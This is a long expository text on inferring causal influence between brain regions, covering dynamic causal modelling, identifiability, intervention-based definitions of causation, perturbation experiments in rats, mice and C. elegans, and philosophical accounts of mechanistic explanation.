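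A more flexible model can fit the data better and still have lower evidence. Suppose the data consist of a single number, 2, which is a coupling plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. One model fixes the coupling at zero, and the other gives it a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If that prior has a variance of 1, the flexible model's evidence is 1.9 times that of the simple model. If the variance is 99, the simple model's evidence is 1.4 times higher, because the wider prior puts much of its probability on large couplings that would have produced quite different data. Whether the comparison favours a connection therefore depends on the prior, even though the data are the same.

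### Neural mass models for EEG

The basic fMRI model summarises each region with one number. EEG tracks activity by the millisecond and can support more detail. Neural mass models add this detail by describing the average behaviour of populations of neurons. Garrido, Kilner and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamic causal modelling of evoked potentials*, use three populations per source: excitatory cells in the middle layer of the cortex that receive input, inhibitory cells in the upper layers, and pyramidal cells in the deep layers that send signals to other areas.

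Each population turns incoming spikes into a voltage and the voltage into a firing rate. In the usual form of the model, the voltage v obeys

d²v/dt² = (h/τ)·input − (2/τ)·dv/dt − v/τ²

where h sets the largest response that the synapses can produce and τ how long the response lasts. An S-shaped curve then converts the voltage into a firing rate, so strong input eventually saturates the cells.

These models distinguish kinds of connection that are treated the same way in the fMRI equation. Forward connections, which carry signals up from the senses, end in the middle layer. Backward connections end outside that layer, and lateral ones reach all layers. Because their targets differ, forward and backward influences produce different waveforms, and a researcher can ask which of them explains a recorded response. Many of the parameters also have a biological meaning, such as the time constant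 of an inhibitory synapse. However, researchers must estimate more unknowns from the same few signals.

### Assumed influence and competing wirings

Friston defines causality in DCM by reference to the equations. In *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2009), he writes that, under the model, activity in one area causes dynamics in another, and these dynamics cause the observations. The causal content comes from the form of the equations, in which x₁ helps to determine the rate at which x₂ changes. This invites an objection:

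1. A dynamic causal model states, before anyone looks at the data, that activity in some regions changes activity in others.
2. Fitting the model estimates the size of these effects on the assumption that they exist.
3. Model comparison only ranks candidates that all make such an assumption.
4. So DCM presupposes causal influence and does not discover it.

Defenders can answer at the third step. The candidate models place influence in different connections, so the data can count against any one of them. In a study by Garrido and colleagues, participants heard a tone every two seconds, usually at 1,000 Hz but at 2,000 Hz in a fifth of cases. The brain responds to the rare tone with an extra negative wave, which in this experiment lasted from about 90 to 190 milliseconds after the tone began. The researchers modelled five sources in the auditory, temporal and frontal cortex and asked which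 connections had to change strength to produce the difference. In one model only the forward connections could change, in a second only the backward ones, and in a third both. A baseline model allowed no change.

In each of the 11 people analysed, all three models beat the baseline. The forward-only model beat the backward-only model in all but one person, although the two had the same number of parameters. The model with both kinds of change won clearly in seven people, and the forward-only model had the highest evidence in the other four. Garrido and colleagues rightly point out that the most flexible model did not win automatically.

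So DCM can reject a hypothesis about where an influence lies. But the models in the study all had the same five sources and the same connections between them, and differed in which connections changed with the tone. Comparing them could not have shown that the response came from a sixth source or that the connections were absent.

Adding more candidate models would help only up to a point. *When Two Become One*, an analysis of causal inference from brain recordings, notes that in DCM, as in Granger causality, different causal structures can be observationally equivalent. A model with a direct connection and one with a hidden common cause, such as the unrecorded region z, could therefore fit the data equally well. In *Structure learning in coupled dynamical systems and dynamic causal modelling* (2019), Jafarian, Zeidman and colleagues, who work on DCM themselves, call picking the true system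 from many plausible candidates "profoundly ill-posed".

In his 2011 comment, Friston denies that leaving out a key region makes the answers misleading. He says that effective connectivity may run through regions outside the model, and that known inputs can stand in for signals from elsewhere. This argument holds when the missing region is a relay. If the parietal region influences the visual one through an unmodelled thalamus, a coupling between them summarises a real influence. But if the missing region drives both of them and no known input tracks its activity, the model would attribute their shared activity to an influence between them that does not exist.

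### One recording, two coupling strengths

A model can have the right wiring and still leave the strength of a connection undetermined. Take one connection from a region with known activity x₁ to a region with hidden activity x₂. The coupling is c, and the instrument multiplies the hidden activity by a gain g:

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + c·x₁

recording = g·x₂

Multiplying the first equation by g gives an equation for the recording alone:

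d(recording)/dt = −recording + g·c·x₁

The recording depends on the coupling c and the gain g only through their product, g·c. A coupling of 0.5 with a gain of 2 gives the same recording as a coupling of 1 with a gain of 1, at every moment and for every input. The data therefore determine the product but not c or g individually. Measuring x₂ directly with an electrode would distinguish the two cases, because the hidden activity is twice as large in the second.

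DCM will nevertheless return a coupling strength, and the priors determine its value. Suppose the prior for the coupling centres on 0.5 and the prior for the gain on 1, while the data fix their product at 1. The estimate of the coupling will be close to 1 if the researcher is nearly certain about the gain, and close to 0.5 if the researcher is nearly certain about the coupling. If both priors are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, the most probable coupling is about 0.71, with a gain of about 1.41. A longer recording would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not help decide between these answers.

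Relative changes in coupling are the same on both accounts, provided that the gain stays constant. If attention raises the coupling by a factor of 1.5, it goes from 0.5 to 0.75 on one account and from 1 to 1.5 on the other. This is a good reason to prefer DCM's estimates of how an experiment changes a connection to its estimates of absolute strength. *Dynamic causal modelling* emphasized experimentally induced changes, and Garrido and colleagues reported their couplings as ratios between the rare and the frequent tone.

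### The dispute over model selection

*Response to commentaries on our paper* (Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues, 2013) defends a 2012 critique of DCM by the same four researchers. The critique challenged DCM on three grounds: the explosion in the number of possible models, the validity of the model selection procedure, and problems with validating the models.

The first complaint follows from the number of possible models. A network of n regions has n(n − 1) possible directed connections, each either present or absent. That makes 64 wirings for three regions, 4,096 for four, about a million for five and about a billion for six. If one experimental input may also modulate any connection that is present, three regions allow 729 models. Anyone who compares only a handful has excluded nearly all the possibilities by judgement. Because the evidence is a relative score, it can favour one model over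 another by 20 to 1 even when both are badly wrong.

Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook*. Friston had already defended the procedure in a 2011 comment answering a different group of critics. He argued there that the complexity term protects against overfitting, so researchers do not have to keep models small by hand, and that searches over hundreds of models had become commonplace. He agreed that parameter estimates depend on the model in which they appear.

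Hundreds of models are still a small part of the 4,096 available for four regions. Researchers have since eased that problem by fitting one model with all the connections and deriving approximate scores for the reduced versions without fitting each of them. The evidence for a model is still relative to the other models in the comparison, however. Friston himself points out that evidence scores are comparable only between models of the same data, and in fMRI, changing the set of regions changes the data. An fMRI researcher therefore has to choose the regions by other means before the comparison starts. Addressing the complaint about validation requires a system in which the right answer is known from something other than DCM.

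### Blood flow and electrodes in epileptic rats

David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) carried out such a test in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*. They used a strain of rats with a genetic form of absence epilepsy, whose seizures last about 20 seconds and recur roughly every minute at rest. Earlier recordings had shown that the seizures begin in the part of the somatosensory cortex that serves the face, and they wanted to know whether fMRI could identify this region as the driver.

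They scanned six rats with fMRI, taking an image every three seconds, while scalp-level EEG marked the seizures. A contrast agent made the scanner sensitive to blood volume instead of the usual BOLD signal. In five other rats they implanted electrodes in the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that may help control seizures. On average, the first spike of each discharge peaked 5.5 milliseconds earlier in the cortex than in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds earlier than in the striatum, although in one rat the thalamus came first. A separate measure of directed synchrony, applied to 72 seizures, also indicated that the cortex led the other two regions.

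The fMRI analyses covered the same three regions. Granger analysis of the raw fMRI signals incorrectly identified the striatum as the driver. The researchers then estimated each region's hemodynamic response, removed it mathematically and repeated the analysis, which identified the somatosensory cortex as the driver of the other two regions.

Unusually slow blood flow in the cortex, where γ was very low, caused the error. The cortex fired first but had the slowest signal. In the DCM fit, its blood response was 21 seconds wide at half its height, compared with 7 seconds in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum.

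DCM accounted for blood flow as part of its normal fitting. David and colleagues compared 15 models, five for each possible driver, and at the group level the five with the cortex as driver had the highest evidence. In two of the six rats the best single model had the striatum as driver, in one of them by an insignificant margin, but when the researchers pooled the models for each driver, the cortex had the highest evidence in every rat.

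Friston called the study one of the most potent validations of DCM and said it clearly pointed to using DCM over Granger causality. The second conclusion goes further than the results, because Granger causality also found the right driver once the blood response was removed. The experiment most directly supports correcting for blood flow, by whichever method. Friston's better argument is that DCM is more practical, because it estimates the blood response as it fits the couplings, whereas the correction in this study relied on EEG recorded during the scan, which most fMRI studies lack.

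DCM also relied on the EEG, because the researchers used the seizure times as the known input and applied it to whichever region each model treated as the driver. They considered only one-way influence, although the cortex and the thalamus are connected in both directions. The electrodes established the order of events in other animals without altering any activity, so the standard of comparison was also observational.

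### Recovering known parameters

Simulated data allow a stricter check on the estimated values, because the researcher sets the true ones. They can also make a method look better than it is. Bielczyk and colleagues discuss a well-known benchmark in which most methods for finding connections in fMRI data do barely better than chance. Its designers generated the data with DCM's equations, so it cannot fairly compare DCM with other methods. Such a simulation shows only whether the fit recovers the true values when the model is correct.

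In *Dynamic causal modelling in probabilistic programming languages*, Baldy, Woodman and colleagues (2025) studied a neural mass model of a single EEG source, with three cell populations, four connections between them and ten unknown parameters. They simulated the voltage of the pyramidal cells, added noise and tried to recover the ten values from that one signal. They used probabilistic programming languages, which are general-purpose tools in which the user writes down a model and the software performs the Bayesian inference.

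With wide priors, 24 runs from random starting points reached different parameter estimates. Some settled on stable but wrong values that reproduced the signal poorly. Narrower priors alone did not guarantee success. Starting each run in the outer tails of the priors worked best, and all 80 runs then recovered the signal and came close to the true parameters. Giving more weight to the runs that predicted the data best also removed the false solutions.

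The study partly supports DCM's usual approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the most probable parameter values. The approximation's results matched those of a much more thorough sampling method. A cruder approximation that ignored correlations between parameters greatly underestimated the uncertainty. Its estimate of one parameter was more than 60 of its own standard deviations from the truth in one software package and more than 260 in another. The sampling method is also now practical, taking under a minute. An earlier attempt with a related, deliberately untuned method ran for 45 hours and produced the equivalent of fewer than 100 independent samples.

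Baldy and colleagues still could not recover one of the four connections, which runs from the pyramidal cells back to the cells that receive the input and had a true strength of 0.42 in the simulation. Removing it from the model left the fit as good as before, whereas removing any of the other three ruined the fit. Because the criteria reward simplicity, every one they tried, including the free energy, preferred the model without the connection, although the data came from a model that had it.

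The connection may have been hard to detect because its effect is small compared with that of the external input. In the model's equations, a connection of strength 0.42 can add or subtract at most 0.21 from the drive to the receiving cells, while the external input supplies 3.94. A weaker input, or a recording from the receiving cells, might have made the connection visible. The simulation also covered only connections within one source, so it does not show how well DCM recovers couplings between regions, which is what most researchers use it for.

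## Causal influence as the result of an intervention

Granger causality and DCM both work from recordings. The intervention reading of "x drives y" is that changing x from outside would change y. An experimenter who can stimulate or silence x can test this directly.

### Seeing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this reading a mathematical form, and the philosopher James Woodward developed it into a general account of causation. On both accounts, x is a cause of y if some intervention on x would change y or the probabilities of its values. Mehler and Kording (2018) adopt a definition of this kind in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* because they think it matches what neuroscientists mean by influence.

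Pearl writes do(x = 2) for setting x to 2. To work out the consequences in a model, one replaces the equation that normally determines x with x = 2 and leaves every other equation alone. In a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effect, this removes all the arrows pointing to x. P(y | do(x = 2)) is the probability distribution of y in the altered system. The ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x = 2), is the distribution of y in the unaltered system on the occasions when x happens to equal 2.

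These can differ even in the two-region system. If a = 0, c = 1 and v = 1, then y(t) = x(t−1) + n(t). If a researcher observes that y is 2, the best estimate of x one step earlier is 1, because x and the noise contribute equally on average. If the researcher sets y to 2, the best estimate of x remains its average, 0, because y no longer depends on x and its value carries no information about x.

Setting x, rather than just observing it, also distinguishes the two observationally equivalent systems described earlier. In the first, x drives y directly, and in the second, a hidden region z drives both. When x is observed to be 2, y averages 1 at the next step in both systems. When x is set to 2, y still averages 1 in the first system but averages 0 in the second.

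Not every way of disturbing x can show that x influences y. Woodward requires, roughly, that an intervention override x's usual causes, affect y only through x, and be unrelated to anything else that affects y. If current from an electrode in x spreads into y, the stimulation fails the second requirement because it also affects y directly. Stimulating x only when the animal is alert fails the third if alertness also affects y. Stimulating at random times removes the link with alertness but does not stop the current from spreading.

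*How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* (Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the value of random assignment with a treatment for depression in which people learn to produce particular patterns of brain activity. If volunteers choose between the treatment and a placebo, younger people may choose the treatment more often, and age may also affect mood. Random assignment removes the link between age and treatment.

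Pearl's theory also gives conditions under which passive data are enough. One is that the researcher has measured variables that block every route by which a common cause could link x and y. In the common-cause example, recording z would be enough. Mehler and Kording argue that brain recordings rarely meet this condition, because the required variables would often include millions of neurons. They show that a missing variable can reverse the apparent sign of an influence. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, but one state of attention makes A active and B quiet while another does the opposite. Data pooled across the two states can then show a negative correlation. Their argument concerns what passive data can guarantee. The error in a given estimate depends on how strongly the missing variables affect both neurons, which the recording does not show.

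### Intervening on the two-region system

In the two-region system, raising x by one unit for a single step raises y by c at the next step. The second region carries part of the increase forward, so y is higher by ac one step later, by a²c the step after that, and so on. If the experimenter keeps x one unit higher at every step, these contributions add up, and the average of y settles at a level that is higher by

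c + ac + a²c + … = c/(1 − a)

With c = 0.5, the shift is 0.5 if a = 0 and 5 if a = 0.9. The connection is equally strong in both cases, but a region that retains 90% of its activity accumulates what it receives. It also responds more slowly, taking seven steps to cover half the distance to its new level.

| c | a | v | Granger value, x to y | Change in y one step after raising x | Change in y if x stays raised |
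|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.5 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.223 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

A Granger value of 0.223 can occur with a sustained response of 0.5, 5 or −5. When v is zero, x never varies on its own, so a passive recording cannot reveal the connection, but stimulating x still can. The sustained response also reflects the receiver's dynamics, which Stokes and Purdon criticized Granger causality for omitting.

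The one-step response and the sustained response are both effects of x on y, so a claim about "the effect" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies how much x changes, for how long, and when y is measured. Intervening on x also does not separate the coupling c from an unknown instrument gain g, because the recorded one-step response is g·c.

### Three questions, and a loop

In *When Two Become One*, Daniel Chicharro and Anders Ledberg separate three questions that researchers often merge: whether a direct causal connection runs from x to y, what mechanism implements it, and how large its effect is. Stimulating x can show whether a direct connection exists, if the experimenter can rule out indirect routes. DCM addresses the mechanism, but its coupling parameters alone do not give the size of the effect, just as c alone does not give the sustained response in the two-region system.

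Chicharro and Ledberg also object to using Granger-type measures to measure the size of an effect. They calculated the transfer entropy for a system in which x switches between two states and y depends on x to an adjustable degree. When x alternated almost predictably, strengthening the connection first raised the transfer entropy and then lowered it. This is because a strongly driven y also alternates predictably, so the past of x adds little to what can be predicted from y's own past. When they directly compared how y behaves given x with and without the connection, the difference grew steadily as the connection strengthened.

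They then ask when an undisturbed brain has such a thing as "the effect of x on y". Their answer is that seeing x take a value and setting it to that value must give the same distribution for y. This holds if y does not influence x and nothing drives both. It holds for the influence of x on y in the two-region system, but it generally fails once y feeds back to x. Suppose that

x(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + e(t)

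y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + 0.5·x(t−1) + n(t)

and that both noises have variance 1. When x happens to be one unit above its average, y is on average 0.75 above its own average at the next step. Setting x one unit above its average raises y by only 0.5. The remaining 0.25 reflects earlier activity in y, which raised x and also persisted in y.

A researcher who records both regions can recover the 0.5 by comparing moments at which y had the same previous value. Chicharro and Ledberg accept this as an effect at one moment, but not as the effect of one region's activity on the other's over time, because y helped determine which values x took.

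The effect of an outside intervention is still well defined in a loop, but it depends on whether the intervention cuts the feedback. If the experimenter clamps x one unit above its average, y settles one unit higher. If the experimenter adds one unit of input to x at every step and leaves the feedback intact, y settles two units higher, because the rise in y raises x further.

Chicharro and Ledberg conclude that the idea of one brain region's effect on another may not be very useful in neuroscience, since most regions connect in both directions. They would rather ask how all the connections together generate the joint activity. This conclusion assumes that the goal is to describe effects within undisturbed activity. They agree that the ordinary interventionist definition works for a doctor who is planning deep brain stimulation and wants to know what it will do.

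### When passive recordings cannot decide

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which no amount of passive data can reveal the direction of influence. On each trial, areas A and B are either both active or both quiet. In a one-way circuit, an outside input activates A on half the trials, and A always activates B. In a two-way circuit, each area receives its own independent input with probability 0.293, and whichever area becomes active always activates the other. At least one input arrives on half the trials, so both areas are again active on half the trials.

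Silencing B distinguishes the two circuits. A is still active on 50% of trials in the one-way circuit, but on only 29.3% in the two-way circuit, because it loses the activations that reached it through B.

Richer recordings can leave a similar ambiguity. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model of the motor cortex to recorded activity. A wide range of solutions had essentially the same error, from a network driven entirely by external inputs, with no connections between its neurons, to one with strong internal connections.

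Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that sophisticated methods infer connections that do not exist, even with unlimited data from every cell in the circuit. They simulated a ring of neurons, all with the same pattern of connections, and varied the strength of all the connections together (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020). When the connections were strong, the ring generated its own patterns of activity, and many unconnected cells became highly correlated.

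To avoid false connections, an inference method has to attribute such correlations to paths through other cells, which it can do reliably only if its model of how the cells respond is right. If the model is somewhat wrong, the method misestimates how much correlation the real paths produce and infers extra connections to account for the difference. Das and Fiete consider some mismatch between a model and a real brain inevitable.

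Das and Fiete's proposed remedy is itself an intervention, in which a broad suppressive signal pushes the network far from its usual activity and the researcher records shortly afterwards. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) points out that this does not require controlling many cells individually. They expect that, with enough of this data, a simple correlation-based method would give much better estimates than a sophisticated method applied to ordinary activity.

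Better inference can also reduce the errors. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) used a graph neural network, a type of artificial network that passes information along the connections of a graph, and resolved the misleading correlations in simulated rings with every neuron recorded and no external input. In real experiments, unrecorded neurons add another source of error. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that unobserved activity biases the estimates when it is correlated over time, and that strong coupling between neurons makes the bias worse.

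### Testing fitted models with perturbations

A researcher can fit a model to passive recordings and then test whether it predicts the result of an intervention that was not in its training data. Sourmpis and colleagues ran this test on simulated circuits and on mice. The interventions were optogenetic, meaning that they used light to activate cells genetically modified to respond to it. Experimenters silence an area by using light to excite its inhibitory cells.

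For the simulation, they built a one-way and a two-way reference circuit with 250 spiking neurons in each of areas A and B. They tuned the circuits to have nearly identical activity without light. They then fitted recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, to 1,000 trials from each circuit, and kept another 1,000 for testing. Each unit represented one recorded neuron, and the fitting procedure had no information about which circuit was one-way.

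One study compared two kinds of network. The generic network had smooth rather than spiking units and allowed any unit to excite or inhibit any other. The biologically constrained network had spiking units and a penalty that kept connections between areas sparse. It also obeyed Dale's law, under which each cell either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Its inhibitory cells could connect only within their own area.

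Choosing between the two networks by their fit to ordinary activity would have selected the worse predictor of interventions. The generic network fitted the unperturbed test trials slightly better. Its distance from the data was 0.16 for the one-way circuit and 0.17 for the two-way circuit, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for the constrained network. But when the researchers silenced or activated area B and measured how often area A responded, the constrained network predicted the changes better. Silencing B had no effect on how often A responded in the one-way reference circuit and lowered it by 3 percentage points in the two-way one, but in the generic network it made A respond on every trial. Averaged over both circuits and both interventions, the error in the predicted change was 48.5 percentage points for the generic network and 7 for the constrained one.

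The researchers then removed the constraints one at a time. Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. If a fitted network allows inhibitory cells in B to reach A, light that excites those cells suppresses A directly, which does not happen in the reference circuit. Spiking and sparse connections made no significant difference to prediction accuracy. They seemed to help the fitted networks reproduce one sign of feedback, an early rise in A's activity when B was stimulated, but Sourmpis and colleagues describe this evidence as subtle.

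The mouse data came from an earlier experiment in which mice felt a touch on a whisker, waited one second for a sound and then licked a spout for water. The researchers fitted networks of 1,500 neurons covering six cortical areas. The generic network again matched ordinary activity better than the constrained network, with a distance of 0.62 against 0.76, but it predicted the effects of silencing less well. Its mean error in predicting the change in licking was 21 percentage points, against 16 for the constrained network. Dale's law and local inhibition again helped most. The experimenters recorded only behaviour during the silencing, so the comparison tested predictions of licking but not of neural activity.

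An error of 16 points is still large, and the advantage over the generic network is much smaller than in the simulation. The constrained network accurately predicted the effects of silencing the primary whisker sensory cortex and two areas involved in licking, but underestimated the effects of silencing the other three areas. The useful constraints concerned the cell types that the light targets. The study therefore supports modelling how an intervention enters a circuit more than it supports adding biological detail in general.

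Knowing the wiring helped similarly in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain. An unconstrained model largely missed one population's input to another and instead used false connections within the receiving population. A model given the possible connections between the populations, but not their strengths, recovered the signs and relative sizes of the influences.

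Some researchers intervene only in the fitted model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Interventional Spatiotemporal Causality in Dynamical Systems*, train a network to reproduce a set of time series, remove one variable's contribution at one delay and measure how the predicted course of another variable changes. In simulated chaotic systems, their scores separated real influences from absent ones perfectly. But those simulations had very little noise, and the method assumes that the recorded histories adequately represent the mechanisms at work. A network can also reproduce recordings well but respond wrongly to interventions, as the generic network in the study by Sourmpis and colleagues did.

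### Stimulating the neurons of a worm one by one

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and anatomists have mapped almost all the connections between them. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the responses of the others. They engineered the worms' neurons to react to light and contain a fluorescent indicator of calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. A focused beam stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, in a mostly random order, while a microscope recorded the rest. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

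The response was consistent enough to pass a strict statistical test in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%. Randi and colleagues call these pairs "functionally connected", but here the term refers to the effect of an intervention, which can travel through any number of intermediate cells, rather than to statistical dependence between signals. The 6% is a lower bound, because for many other pairs there was too little evidence to tell whether there was a response.

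Neurons with a direct anatomical connection were more likely to respond to each other, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no response. Since signals can also take indirect routes, the researchers simulated the whole anatomical network, setting connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene expression. The predictions had an R² below zero, meaning they fit the measured responses worse than predicting the same average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor.

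Part of the mismatch arises because neurons also release signalling molecules that diffuse to cells they do not touch. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. These responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons in which the response seemed to depend entirely on this kind of release.

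Randi and colleagues also tried to predict correlations between neurons' activity in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, the wiring-based simulation did somewhat better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best, especially when it drove a selected set of six neurons. They used the effects of interventions to predict correlations, the reverse of most connectivity research. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes evidence that inhibiting several highly connected neurons disrupts correlations across the worm's brain.

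A later paper by the same group, *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), found further differences between wiring and signalling. Each network has a "rich club", a group of neurons with especially many connections, but only the pair AVEL and AVER belonged to both. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the two networks also divide into different communities of neurons, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ.

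However, The Transmitter describes a model by Matthew Creamer and colleagues that learned from part of the atlas and predicted the remaining responses, including those between neurons with no direct connection. The model did well when the researchers restricted it to the worm's real wiring, and poorly when they scrambled the wiring or removed the restriction. The wiring therefore contains much of the information needed to predict the responses, but researchers have to learn from activity how signals combine along it.

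### Limits of real interventions

Real interventions in a brain rarely meet Woodward's conditions exactly. Suppose that x and y are not connected and that y retains 90% of its activity from one step to the next. If an experimenter holds x one unit higher and a tenth of the stimulation leaks into y at every step, y eventually rises by one unit. The experimenter would report that x has a substantial effect on y when it has none. Randi and colleagues limited this leakage by confining their beam to a volume about the size of one neuron, which is much harder to do in a large brain.

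The intervention can also interfere with the measurement. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) analysed recordings from electrodes inside human brains and had to exclude the channels at the stimulated sites because the stimulation saturated them. If researchers cannot measure how much x changed, they can tell from a response in y that x influences y, but not how strongly.

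Compensation can hide x's influence on y. If an experimenter destroys x and tests y a week later, y may behave normally because its other inputs have strengthened, even though x used to drive it. Srinivasan and Stevens argue that nervous systems tolerate faults, which gives a reason to expect such cases. Silencing x briefly leaves less time for compensation, but if y needs steady background input from x to work, sudden silence will disrupt y even when the moment-to-moment changes in x have no bearing on the task.

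An intervention may also put the brain into a state it would never reach naturally. This does not matter in the linear two-region system, because one unit of x adds c to y at any level of activity. Real neurons saturate, so their response to a very strong stimulus may be a poor guide to how they normally behave. Randi and colleagues therefore chose brief pulses that produced responses about as large as those to natural odours. Their worms were still unusual, because the researchers had immobilised them and the engineered strain is sluggish even when free to move. After the drug treatment that switches on its light-sensitive proteins, it crawls at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

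Intervening on one neuron at a time can also miss influences that depend on combinations. If either of two neurons is enough to activate a third, silencing one has no effect on the third while the other is active. Randi and colleagues say that finding such interactions will require stimulating several neurons at once. The 188 neurons in the worm's head form 17,578 pairs and more than a million groups of three.

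## When a causal description counts as an explanation

A researcher who knows which neurons respond when others are stimulated knows how to produce those responses, but may not be able to explain why the animal behaves as it does. Colombo and Weinberger (2017), in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*, accept that even a complete causal map of the brain might not explain a behaviour, because it may be unclear which causal relations on the map matter for it. Philosophers have two main accounts of what is missing. Mechanists want a description of the parts that produce the behaviour and how they work together. Difference-making theorists want to know what the behaviour depends on, and they accept answers at any level of detail.

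### Parts, activities and organisation

The modern mechanist account draws heavily on *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. At a synapse, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include release, diffusion and binding. The organisation matters because the same molecules would transmit no signal if the receptors were elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists mostly offer descriptions like this rather than strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

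Many things affect a behaviour without belonging to its mechanism, so mechanists need a way to tell which parts to include. Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a part of the system that shows the behaviour.
2. Changing the component's activity changes the behaviour.
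3. Changing the behaviour changes the component's activity.

By Craver's criterion, the parietal region would be part of the mechanism for detecting a faint target if silencing it made people miss targets and starting the task made it more active. But the region's blood supply would also meet the criterion, because cutting off the blood would impair detection and performing the task increases blood flow. To exclude the blood supply, Craver needs a further requirement, such as that interfering with a component disrupts this behaviour in particular and not everything the region does. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues more generally that the mechanist account needs further constraints (*New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*).

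The third condition also fits poorly with the usual definition of an intervention, which must affect the outcome only through the variable the experimenter sets. Detecting a target partly consists of parietal activity, so an experimenter can't change detection first and parietal activity as a result. Asking someone to start the task changes both at once, and shows that the parietal region is active during the task.

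Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, apply the mechanist account to equations. They argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. One of their cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of how people coordinate their hands. Someone who moves both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, will involuntarily switch to a mirror-image movement on speeding up. The model describes this with the phase difference φ between the fingers, which is 180° for parallel movement and 0° for mirror-image movement:

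dφ/dt = −k·sin φ − 2m·sin 2φ

Near 180°, a small deviation δ changes at the rate (k − 4m)δ. Deviations shrink while m is more than a quarter of k, so parallel movement is stable. Faster movement corresponds to a lower ratio of m to k. Once the ratio falls below a quarter, deviations grow and the fingers switch.

The model predicts the switch well, but φ describes the fingers, and k and m don't correspond to any parts of the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model redescribes the behaviour without explaining it. By the same standard, DCM for fMRI does better, because each coupling stands for an influence between two identified regions, and the neural mass models used for EEG map onto more of the mechanism. A plausible mapping is necessary for explanation but not sufficient. A model may have one and still be wrong, for example if it includes a coupling between two regions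 that instead share a hidden common cause.

Ross also attributes to Kaplan and Craver the claim that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Difference-making theorists dispute both this claim and the mapping requirement.

### Dependence without the details

James Woodward set out the leading difference-making account in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, we explain an outcome by showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. A relationship between x and y can support such an explanation if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on x, at least over some range of values. The explanation need not mention anything between x and y.

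Suppose that in two brains, raising parietal activity by one unit raises visual activity by half a unit. The influence is direct in the first brain but passes through the thalamus in the second, with a coupling of 1 on the way in and 0.5 on the way out. For Woodward, the parietal increase explains the visual increase in both brains. A mechanist would say that this dependence still needs explaining. Both agree that knowing the route adds something, because it shows that disabling the thalamus would abolish the influence only in the second brain. Woodward would call the fuller account a better explanation because it lets us answer more questions about what would happen under different conditions, while the mechanist denies that the simpler account was an explanation.

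Difference-making theorists and mechanists divide in the same way over the finger-movement model. An experimenter can set the speed, and the model correctly predicts the effect. A difference-making theorist can therefore say that the movement switched because the speed passed a threshold. A mechanist still wants to know what in the nervous system produces the threshold.

The best argument for higher-level explanation comes from cases where different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a model that explains why neurons with different molecular details share a firing pattern. It does this by showing that the pattern doesn't depend on those details, so adding the details of one neuron would make the explanation worse. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a similar case for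 computations that recur across different circuits.

Mechanists can respond by loosening the mapping requirement. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that certain artificial neural networks count as good mechanistic models of the brain under the right notion of mapping. If a mapping may be abstract enough to cover many different neurons, the two accounts differ less. But the requirement was meant to rule out models, and this looser version rules out fewer.

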